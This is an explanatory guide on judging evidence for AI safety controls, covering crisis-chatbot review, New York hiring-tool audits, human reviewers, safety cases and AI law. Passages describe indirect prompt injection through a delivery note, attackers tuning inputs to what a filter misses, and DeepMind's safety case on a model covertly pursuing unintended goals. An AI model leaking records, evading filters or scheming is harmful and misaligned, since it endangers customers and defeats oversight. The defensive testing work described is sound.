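Suppose the crisis chatbot's developer learns that its model is at its worst around the fortieth message, and adds a control. A filter flags long conversations that mention despair. A trained reviewer must read each flagged conversation within an hour and can take over from the chatbot. A year later, a regulator asks whether the control works. If the company says yes, it could be making any of four claims:

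- The control exists. The company has a filter and has hired reviewers.
- Its design is sound. If the filter and the reviewers did what the procedure requires, they would stop the chatbot from encouraging users to act on suicidal thoughts.
- It operates as designed. The filter and the reviewers do what the procedure requires.
- It reduces the failure. Fewer users get harmful replies than would get them without the control.

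The reviewers may exist, but an hour is too long if the harmful reply comes ten minutes after the flag. A ten-second limit would fix the design, but it won't help overnight if nobody works the night shift. Even a review that runs perfectly might not protect people, because users who dislike being watched could move to a chatbot without reviewers.

The claims about design and operation come from auditing. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's financial controls, directs auditors to test the two separately. A control is designed effectively if it could prevent or detect serious errors or fraud when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it runs as designed and the person running it has that competence and authority. Both tests require the auditor to know what the control is for. AICPA (2019), the American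 accountants' professional body, defines a control's objective in terms of the risks the control is meant to reduce.

The PCAOB standard also ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff about the control, watching them work, inspecting documents, and independently performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own. To perform the crisis review again, an auditor could take 200 flagged conversations, decide what a reviewer should have done about each, and compare those decisions with what the reviewer did.

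| Claim | Evidence it needs, for the crisis review |
|---|---|
| The control exists | The written procedure, the filter's code, the staff list |
| Its design is sound | How soon after a flag past conversations turned harmful, compared with the one-hour limit |
| It operates as designed | Flagged conversations that an auditor reviews again, and known harmful ones slipped into the queue |
| It reduces the failure | The rate of harmful replies with the control and without it |

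Auditors don't have to show that a control reduces failures. Under AS 2201, a serious weakness can exist even if the accounts contain no serious error, as long as the controls could reasonably be expected to miss one. This rule is sensible because a year without serious errors may be luck. But it also means a control can pass both of the auditor's tests before anyone has measured how many failures it prevents.

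Measuring how many failures a control prevents requires comparing results with and without it. The company can't ethically withhold review from half of its users in crisis, but it can run the comparison with simulated users. If 40 of 1,000 simulated conversations end in a harmful reply without the control and 12 of 1,000 do with it, the control prevents about 70% of the failures in conversations like those.

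### A law that requires an audit

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much the four claims can differ. Since July 2023, the city has enforced the law, which allows employers to screen applicants with certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The relevant failure is a tool unfairly rejecting people because of their race or sex.

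The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio. *The Rules of the City of New York* defines it as the selection rate for one category of people divided by the selection rate for the most selected category. If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

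An impact ratio can show that a tool selects one group less often than another, but not why. A hospital's tool may select men at a lower rate because a smaller share of the male applicants have a nursing license. The ratio can also be 1, meaning both groups are selected at the same rate, when a tool treats qualified people unequally. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of each group is qualified, and the tool selects 40 of each. If 36 of the selected men are qualified but only 20 of the selected women are, a qualified man had a 72% chance of selection and a qualified woman had a 40% chance.

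Another kind of test is needed to find out whether a tool treats equally qualified people differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models matched pairs of résumés and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen, using 24,024 paired job postings per model. They found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between older and newer models, so an employer's correction for the old bias could now make the bias worse.

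Small samples are another difficulty. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap as large as 40% to 30% would arise by chance about 14% of the time even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, it would arise less than once in 100,000 times. The gap breaks the four-fifths rule in both cases. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test built on 24 invented applicant profiles, one model selected white male names 50.0% of the time and Black female names 64.6% of the time. The ratio of 0.774 breaks the rule, but the paper treats it as a reason to look further rather than as a finding about any deployed system.

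#### Pooled, missing and invented data

The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers, even if they use the tool to fill different kinds of jobs. Pooling can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool screens 100 men and 100 women for each of two jobs. For one job it selects 50 men and 30 women, and for the other 30 men and 50 women. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 1.

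Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in about four million real applications screened by one vendor's algorithms between 2018 and 2022. Across all applications, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so an audit of the pooled data would have found nothing wrong. But when they examined each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and that about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

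For tools that score applicants, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But an employer that interviews only the top 20 of 200 applicants might interview 18 men and two women. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, conclude that the metric can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

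The published audits have worse problems. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find. Most used records of real applicants, but 16% relied on "test data", for which the city has set no requirements. In some of these, the auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. The result of such an audit doesn't depend on how badly the tool discriminates, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

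In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, which can hide a low impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.89, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, it selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.59. Gerchick and colleagues ran this worst-case calculation on the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share was still 28%.

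#### Who complies, and who checks

Few employers publish an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide that their tools aren't covered. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or isn't subject to it, which is the situation the paper's title refers to.

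The city's checking has been weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real, the agency's detection rate was at best about 6%. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. A lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers comply.

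DCWP has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 positions to the agency of 450 and create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. More employers may publish audits as a result, but more published audits won't improve what the audits measure.

An employer can comply fully with the law without acting on its audit results, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms. This gap in the law's design matters because more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contain an impact ratio below 0.8. The law's supporters can fairly reply that other laws already prohibit discrimination and that a published audit gives applicants and their lawyers somewhere to start. Illinois addresses discrimination more directly. Under a law in effect since January 2026, an employer there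 commits a civil rights violation if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

To test whether Local Law 144 reduces discrimination, a researcher could send matched applications to employers inside and outside the city, before and after the city employers publish their first audit, and see whether the gap in callbacks narrows. Counting published audits can't establish this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also points out that the law doesn't specify whether the audit must cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The difference matters because a manager can discriminate even when the tool is fair.

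### Whether human reviewers catch errors

A log of signatures shows only that a person was present, but companies often promise that a person will check an AI system's decisions and offer such a log as proof.

Timestamps can be more revealing. A reviewer who approves 1,200 long conversations in an eight-hour shift has spent an average of 24 seconds on each, which isn't enough to read forty messages. That alone shows that the control isn't operating as designed. Showing that it is takes more work. Similarly, under AS 2201, auditors need less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does.

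Experiments on doctors give the best numbers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with citations and could revise their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. This gain mostly reflects how often the AI corrected the doctors, so it doesn't prove that a hospital's doctors are a good check on the AI.

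The relevant cases are those in which the AI was wrong. When a doctor started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The rate was 34.8% (8 of 23 cases) when the doctor thought at least one citation supported the AI's answer, and 92% (23 of 25) when the doctor thought none did. The groups are small, and the citations may not have caused the difference, since doctors the AI has already persuaded may judge its citations more favorably.

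The AI in the study was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, so as a check on the AI they caught about a third of its errors. Before they saw its answers, they had been right in 48 of the same 92. The AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, which was more often than the doctors were with its help. The questions came from public benchmarks that the model may have seen in training, so its advantage could easily shrink or vanish with real patients.

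Experience helps radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the rate of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Another experiment in the same review found that bad advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person, so replacing the AI with a confident colleague wouldn't necessarily help.

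*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a randomized study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

A test has to contain enough AI errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists with AI assistance changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1% of 5,264 readings. The assistance helped, but the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so a pathologist who accepted every AI diagnosis would have scored almost as well as one who checked them all.

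Ordinary work has the same shortage of errors, which a company can fix by planting some. If it slips 100 decisions it knows are wrong into a month's queue of 5,000 and the reviewers stop 66, their detection rate is about 66%. The company should also count how many correct decisions they overturn, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 100. The planted errors need to be as hard to spot as real ones, so a fluent wrong answer with a convincing citation is a better test than a typing mistake.

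### A refusal and a locked database

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can search personnel files. Employees must not see each other's salaries. Testers ask for a colleague's salary in 1,000 different ways, and the assistant refuses every time.

A colleague's number could stay private in two very different systems. The database might return the colleague's file to the model, which reads it and declines to reveal the number, or the database might check who is asking and never release the file. According to an advisory in SC Media, the first outcome depends on how the model behaves and the second on what the system around it permits, and ordinary attack tests can't tell them apart.

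The advisory recommends assuming that the model cooperates with the attacker. A tester can replace the model with a short program that requests every file using an ordinary employee's login, and check that the database refuses to return the salary. If it does, no choice of words will get the salary out of the database through that login. The model's refusals give a much weaker guarantee. By the rule of three, 1,000 attempts without a leak are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or about one leak in 330 tries, and a curious employee can keep rewording the question.

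The refusal test is still useful alongside the database test. A payroll clerk's assistant has to read salaries to do its job, so only the model's behavior stops it from pasting one into the wrong email. A permission rule also can't stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, because no file is involved. The advisory has no data on how often companies mistake a refusal for a locked database, but the database test takes little enough effort to be worth running anyway, and repeating whenever the company connects the assistant to new files.

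### Certificates and documented processes

A buyer who can't run any of these tests may ask for a certificate. The claims a certificate supports depend on what the auditor examined. Many software companies give customers SOC 2 reports. A Type 1 report covers the design of security controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period of months. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organization's system for managing AI, so a company can hold one and still release a chatbot that drifts.

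There is a good case for this kind of evidence. Controls matter before anything has gone wrong, and for a rare failure the alternative may be to wait for a disaster or run hundreds of thousands of trials. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) argues that investors must be able to trust a company's figures, and that managers can report reliable figures partly because well-designed controls operate effectively. Most investors will never inspect a ledger. With written procedures, an auditor also knows what to test, and others can find out afterwards who skipped a step.

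A missing certificate can be more informative than a certificate. Suppose 90% of companies with a working control have a certificate, and so do 60% of companies whose control doesn't work. Having a certificate multiplies the odds that the control doesn't work by 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67, while lacking one multiplies those odds by 0.40/0.10, or 4. A buyer can reasonably eliminate companies that lack a certificate and then test the controls of those that remain.

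The value of a certificate also depends on how often the auditor withholds it. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether hiring tools had "passed" its standards, but no published audit in which it failed a tool, even though some of the tools that passed were missing demographic data for most applicants. Employers may not have published the audits that their tools failed. A buyer can ask the auditor what share of clients fail and which tests they fail.

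### Do two layers make one strong control?

Developers often defend a weak control by pointing out that there is another one behind it. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful conversations, it is tempting to multiply 0.10 by 0.10 and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the filters' misses are independent. If filter B misses half of the conversations that filter A misses, 5% get through. If both filters miss the same conversations, 10% get through and filter B adds nothing.

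Filters can fail together without sharing any code, because some conversations are harder for every filter. Suppose 80% of harmful conversations are blunt, and two filters each miss 2% of them. The other 20% rely on hints, and each filter misses 42% of those. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of conversation, the share that gets past both filters is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or about 3.6%.

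To test whether the filters fail independently, the company should run both on the same 1,000 known harmful conversations, with B also checking those that A has blocked. If each filter misses 100 and the misses are independent, about ten conversations should get past both. If 40 do, the misses are strongly related and the combined miss rate is around 4% rather than 1%. The company should count each kind of harm separately, since the filters' misses may overlap much more on some kinds than on others. Under AS 2201, auditors don't normally need to test redundant controls unless redundancy is itself an objective, as it is here.

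Hiring tools from a single vendor show how inaccurate the multiplication can be. In Bommasani and colleagues' data, the algorithms rejected an average of 41.8% of applications. If every application had that chance of rejection independently, about one in 6,000 people who applied for ten positions would be rejected for all ten. The actual figure was 4%, or one in 25. This simple baseline is too low because some of those people applied to more selective positions and some companies shared the same model. But in the researchers' own analysis, the rate was still higher than chance predicted. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to large American firms, rejections very closely matched the prediction for independent decisions.

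A human reviewer is often the second layer, and Chanda and colleagues' study makes it possible to measure how much the reviewer's errors overlap with the AI's. The AI was wrong in 12.5% of the 736 decisions and the unaided doctors in 29.2%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions. Both were wrong in 44, presumably because some questions were hard for everybody. After the doctors saw the AI's answers, the number rose to 61. A company can avoid that last increase by having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer and examining any disagreement more closely, though this takes more of the reviewers' time.

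An attacker trying to get past both filters won't send a random sample of harmful conversations. In the example with 40 joint misses, filter B missed 40 of the 100 conversations that filter A missed. An attacker who has learned what A misses and sends only that will succeed 40% of the time.

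## Judging an existing test, step by step

A company releasing a chatbot may have a benchmark score, a red-team report, a certificate and a calculation about two filters. A buyer still has to work out how these are supposed to show that the chatbot is safe. In nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries, companies often write that reasoning down in a document called a safety case. AISI, following the UK Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

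*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a yearly chance below one in ten million of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. The scope gives the conditions under which the case holds. The other two parts are the evidence and the arguments that the system meets its objectives. Readers should presume that the system is unsafe until the arguments convince them that it is safe, and the arguments must include reasons why the evidence is relevant and sufficient. Outsiders can dispute written reasons more easily than a score alone.

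### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases use the claims-arguments-evidence form. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is an artifact, such as a test report, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule for inferring the claim from those facts. In a full case these form a tree, with one broad claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence at the bottom.

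For the crisis chatbot, the claim is that users in distress are safe, and the evidence is 990 refusals. The argument connecting them would have to be something like "a model that refuses blunt requests also behaves well forty messages into a conversation". Few engineers would endorse that argument if it were written down, but it is easy to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found a published AI framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

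In *Assurance 2.0*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2020), two computer scientists who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, want each step to be deductive if possible, meaning that if the narrower claims are all true, the broader one must be true as well. Their example is the claim that a testing process is sound, which rests on three narrower claims: the program that judges the results is correct, the procedure is correct, and the engineers tested the software that people will use. The step is deductive only with a further claim, that nothing else could make the process unsound. Somebody then has to defend that claim, and may not be able to.

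Confidence should also fall quickly as an argument gets longer. If a case depends on 20 independent claims and its authors are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 36% sure that all 20 are true.

### Something measured and something useful

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes a measured claim, which describes the evidence, from a useful claim, which interprets it. Test reports often merge the two. In the paper's software testing example, the measured claim is that tests meeting a demanding standard of coverage found no errors, and the useful claim is that the program contains no code that can never run. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one requires a theory of why tests of that kind would reveal such code.

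Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) work through a reliability case like those engineers make for some nuclear systems. An analyst concludes from a report of N passed tests that a system rarely fails. Bloomfield and Rushby first separate the measured claim, "the system passed N tests", from the inference that the system is reliable. Then they ask whether an unreliable system could also have passed N tests. It could, because the claim allows for failures between the passes. A system that fails one test in ten will pass 1,000 tests after about 1,111 attempts. The measured claim therefore has to become "N successes in a row, with no other failures". The inference still needs its own support, including evidence that the tests resemble real use and that their outcomes were judged correctly.

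*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends that the claim attached directly to the evidence be an agreed fact, with any further inference argued separately. A reader judging someone else's test can apply this by looking for a statement that both the seller and a hostile critic would accept, and treating everything beyond it as open to argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby think AI developers have plenty of measurements but few theories for drawing useful conclusions from them. Detection rates from reference models supply part of such a theory. Aircraft engineers also begin testing with good reason to believe that their software has few or no critical faults, as *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains. Someone who is already 95% sure of this can draw a much stronger conclusion from hours of testing without a failure than someone who knows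 nothing about the system. Developers of language models can rarely justify such confidence before testing, so the same failure-free hours should reassure them less.

### Listing what would break the inference

A defeater is something that, if true, would break an inference in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which weaken the link between the evidence and the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. For example, a claim about this year's model is undercut if the company tested last year's model instead, and rebutted by a transcript of this year's model failing. By the time the case is finished, its authors should have answered every defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining risk.

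*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why each doubt is on the list, what it assumes and how much damage it could do, particularly for doubts that are dismissed. It also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which are doubts that people list knowing they can answer them. A list of 50 such doubts can still look rigorous.

The open defeaters, or unresolved doubts, listed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) are more troubling. One is that two claims about a model's inability rest on the same proxy tests, so they don't support each other independently. Another is that the human scores used for comparison were noisy, and the comparison reverses on two of five tasks. A third, rated high, is that employees who keep using AI agents may change their behavior in ways nobody can foresee, which more evidence can't fix. The paper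 treats open defeaters as showing where more work is needed, rather than as signs that the case will fail. That is reasonable while the company is still deciding. At release, it is better to apply the stricter rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), under which the case has failed if nobody can remove or reduce a significant doubt.

Outsiders can find defeaters that a safety case's authors missed. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's published case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. One premise of the case is that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI system would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled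 humans to cause it.

The reviewers looked for counterexamples and offered two. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required stealth. Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as severe harm, but the CrowdStrike loss is above it, and one counterexample is enough. DeepMind could answer that both were accidents, but someone who released the same update on purpose would have done the same damage before anyone could stop it.

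Barrett and colleagues also judged that DeepMind's test results moderately support the claim that the model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They didn't give numerical probabilities because they thought these would be too subjective. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case so that outsiders could review it.

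### The Nimrod, and the danger of arguing for safety

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and probably the best-known critic of safety cases, considers this confirmation bias a central problem with them. In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae says she also worries that regulators who read a safety case slip into thinking like its writers when they should act as adversaries.

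The best-known example is the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire in midair over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry's report, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

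Charles Haddon-Cave, who led that inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that 40% of the risks in the document had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The manufacturers wrote it without involving the crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod, few of whom knew that it existed. He complains that military safety cases in general were written to argue that equipment was safe instead of to examine why it might not be, and so became "self-fulfilling prophesies". If a safety case would have the same conclusion for a sound aircraft and a dangerous one, that conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1, however long the document is.

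Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended keeping them, making them shorter, writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. The ministry kept safety cases, and its manual *MASSC Issue 3* uses the Nimrod as an example of what to avoid.

Other defenders concede part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of it as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. A contributor to another mailing-list thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knows companies that present the same equipment both to regulators who require safety cases and to civil aviation regulators. The contributor sees no systematic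 bias in how assessors work with safety cases, but this is one person's impression, and it would also be consistent with both systems being equally biased. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence about whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

The Nimrod shows that a safety case can be worthless, but not whether the aircraft would have been safer without one, because the same assumption that it was "safe anyway" could have spoiled any other review. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. Companies therefore need people whose job is to look for reasons a system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe, which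 needs only one strong defeater to succeed. If that team finds nothing, AISI advises asking for a positive argument that its members were capable enough and had good reason to try hard.

### Eight questions about a customer-records test

A buyer usually gets a claim and a number, not a full safety case, but can rebuild the missing argument by asking questions in order. Suppose an online pharmacy claims that its customer-service agent "will not disclose one customer's records to another". The agent is a language model that chats with customers on the pharmacy's website and can look up orders, addresses and prescriptions. As evidence, the pharmacy reports that 1,000 attack prompts produced no leaks.

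A clinic that may send its patients to the pharmacy asks how the test worked. The pharmacy's safety team wrote 40 attack prompts and had another model reword each one in 25 ways. Every prompt asked for the details of another (invented) customer. The team sent each prompt from a test account as the first message of a new conversation, and a program then searched the replies for those details.

#### What exactly is the failure?

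The pharmacy's claim covers at least two failures. Someone might trick the agent into revealing a customer's details, or the agent might confuse two customers with the same name and show one of them the other's prescriptions. Attack prompts don't test for mix-ups, so the clinic asks for separate evidence of those. The failure it examines here is "A person using the website chat deliberately gets another customer's address or prescriptions from the agent." For example, a violent man might use the chat to find out where his former wife lives.

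The claim also needs a maximum leak rate in place of "will not", because no finite test can establish a rate of zero. The pharmacy expects about 200 real attempts a month, or 2,400 a year. If the clinic would tolerate one leak a year, the agent can leak in at most one of every 2,400 attempts.

#### How does the control stop it?

The model has instructions to discuss only the customer's own records. The pharmacy's engineers believe the database also checks who is logged in and blocks access to anybody else's file, but none of them has tested this. Since 1,000 clean replies could result from either the model refusing or the database blocking access, the clinic should assume for now that the model's behavior is the only barrier.

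#### Would the test have caught it?

By the rule of three, zero leaks in 1,000 independent attempts gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the leak rate. At that rate, 200 real attempts a month would produce an expected 0.6 leaks a month, or about seven a year.

The prompts weren't independent, though, because they came in families of 25. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones. That raises the ceiling to about 1% and the expected leaks to two a month. An agent that leaks in one attempt out of 200, or about once a month, would have roughly a 23% chance of passing the test, compared with under 1% if all 1,000 prompts were independent.

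The pharmacy should also run the same prompts on a copy of the agent without the privacy instruction. If the copy leaks hundreds of times, the test can at least catch a crude fault. If it never leaks, the original result gives no reason to trust the model, because the database check may be preventing leaks or the invented customers may have had no records to reveal.

#### Does the score measure disclosure?

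The program looks for exact matches, so it would miss "Yes, she's still at the same place on Elm Street". It would also miss an agent that refuses in the chat while emailing the order history to the attacker. To estimate how much it misses, the pharmacy could write 50 replies that disclose information in various ways and run the program on them. If the program catches 40, it misses about a fifth of disclosures like those, and the ceiling rises from 1% to about 1.3%.

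This is easy to fix if the pharmacy saved the agent's replies and actions, because staff can improve the program and score the same 1,000 conversations again. If the new program catches all 50 planted disclosures and still finds no leaks in the test, the ceiling returns to about 1%.

#### Does the proxy lead to the harm?

This test is much closer to the harm than a biology quiz is to an epidemic, because revealing a hidden address does most of the damage. But the former husband can keep trying, and at a leak rate of 1%, 20 independent attempts would give him about an 18% chance of getting the address.

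He could also give up on the chat and call the pharmacy, where a helpful employee may be easier to fool than the agent. The test is evidence only about the agent, so the pharmacy shouldn't use it to tell patients that their addresses are safe.

#### Do conditions match?

Real attackers change their approach when the agent refuses. Some may use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read later, such as a note to the delivery driver. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) draws on a Google DeepMind report to argue that testing defenses against it with attacks that don't adapt to those defenses can produce false confidence.

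Suppose 20 of the 200 monthly attempts are of kinds that the test left out. All 20 could succeed without contradicting the test result, so the ceiling rises from two leaks a month to about 22.

The agent may also have changed since the test. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build products on another developer's model, which the developer can update without the companies' knowledge.

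#### What would defeat the inference?

The clinic can now list the facts that would break the argument, with a quick check for each.

| Possible defeater | What would follow | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| A customer has already reported a leak | The claim that the agent will not disclose records is false | Search the complaints log |
| The invented customers had no records | The agent had nothing to leak | Look up ten of them in the test database |
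| The model or its instructions have changed | The result describes an older agent | Compare the test record with the live system |
| The test account had tighter limits than real accounts | The website may be easier to attack | Compare the two sets of permissions |
| An attacker who adapts gets through | The 1% ceiling doesn't cover the attacks that matter most | Give a skilled tester two days |

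The complaints log should come first, because reading it takes an hour and one confirmed leak would settle the matter. An empty log is much weaker evidence, since a victim may never learn how somebody found her address.

#### What claim is left?

Samadi wants readers of a public claim to see what was tested, which safeguards were on, what kind of attacker was assumed and what doubt remains. If the first four checks turn up nothing and the pharmacy hasn't yet hired the skilled tester, it can defend this claim: "In March, the current version of our agent, with its normal safeguards, did not reveal another customer's address or prescriptions in any of 1,000 single-message attacks of 40 types. For attacks like these, we are 95% confident that it leaks less than about 1% of the time."

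That is far from both "will not disclose" and one leak a year. To support the yearly figure with prompts alone, the pharmacy would need to run about 7,200 independent attacks without a leak, and the result would still apply only to attacks like the ones it tried.

Testing the database directly, as in the salary example, would take less effort and could support a much stronger conclusion. A script that connects to the database the same way the agent does could log in as each of 500 invented customers and request the records of the other 499. At 50 requests a second, all 249,500 would take less than an hour and a half. If the database releases even one record, the pharmacy should fix the permissions before writing any more prompts. If it refuses every request, the pharmacy has good evidence that this database won't leak records, even to an attacker who adapts. The agent may have other routes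 to customer data, such as the email system or its memory of earlier conversations, and each needs its own test.

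## What laws ask to be shown, and how to decide when it cannot be

The pharmacy doesn't have to answer the clinic's questions. A regulator can compel answers, but only to questions written into the law. The main texts for developers of the most capable AI models are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and guidance from the US standards agency NIST. They differ in how closely they tie a test to a failure.

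### What the texts require

The AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on how much computing power went into training. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with standardized, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 doesn't specify which failures the tests should look for.

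The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly answers that question. Developers sign it voluntarily, and those that follow it can use it to show they comply with the Act. It lists four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Signatories must write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm, test the model with those risks in mind, and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Their tests must be reproducible and have both internal validity, meaning the result isn't an accident of the method, and external validity. These requirements cover most of the chain from failure to decision. But the Code sets no minimum detection rate, so a developer could offer a careful, reproducible test that would usually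 miss the failure.

SB 53 defines the failures it covers more precisely. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The list includes expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish how they assess these risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize the assessment and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough.

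NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves each organization to decide which failures to test for. The organization identifies its system's risks, then chooses how to measure them, starting with the most significant. It should also document any risk it will not or cannot measure. A buyer would learn a lot from that information, but few developers would volunteer it.

| Text | Failure it names | What connects the test to the failure |
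|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | None beyond "systemic risk" | The developer's own choice of tests |
| Code of Practice | Four broad risks | Written scenarios and standards of validity |
| SB 53 | Listed incidents with a threshold of harm | The developer's published account of its assessment |
| NIST framework | None | The organization's own list of risks |

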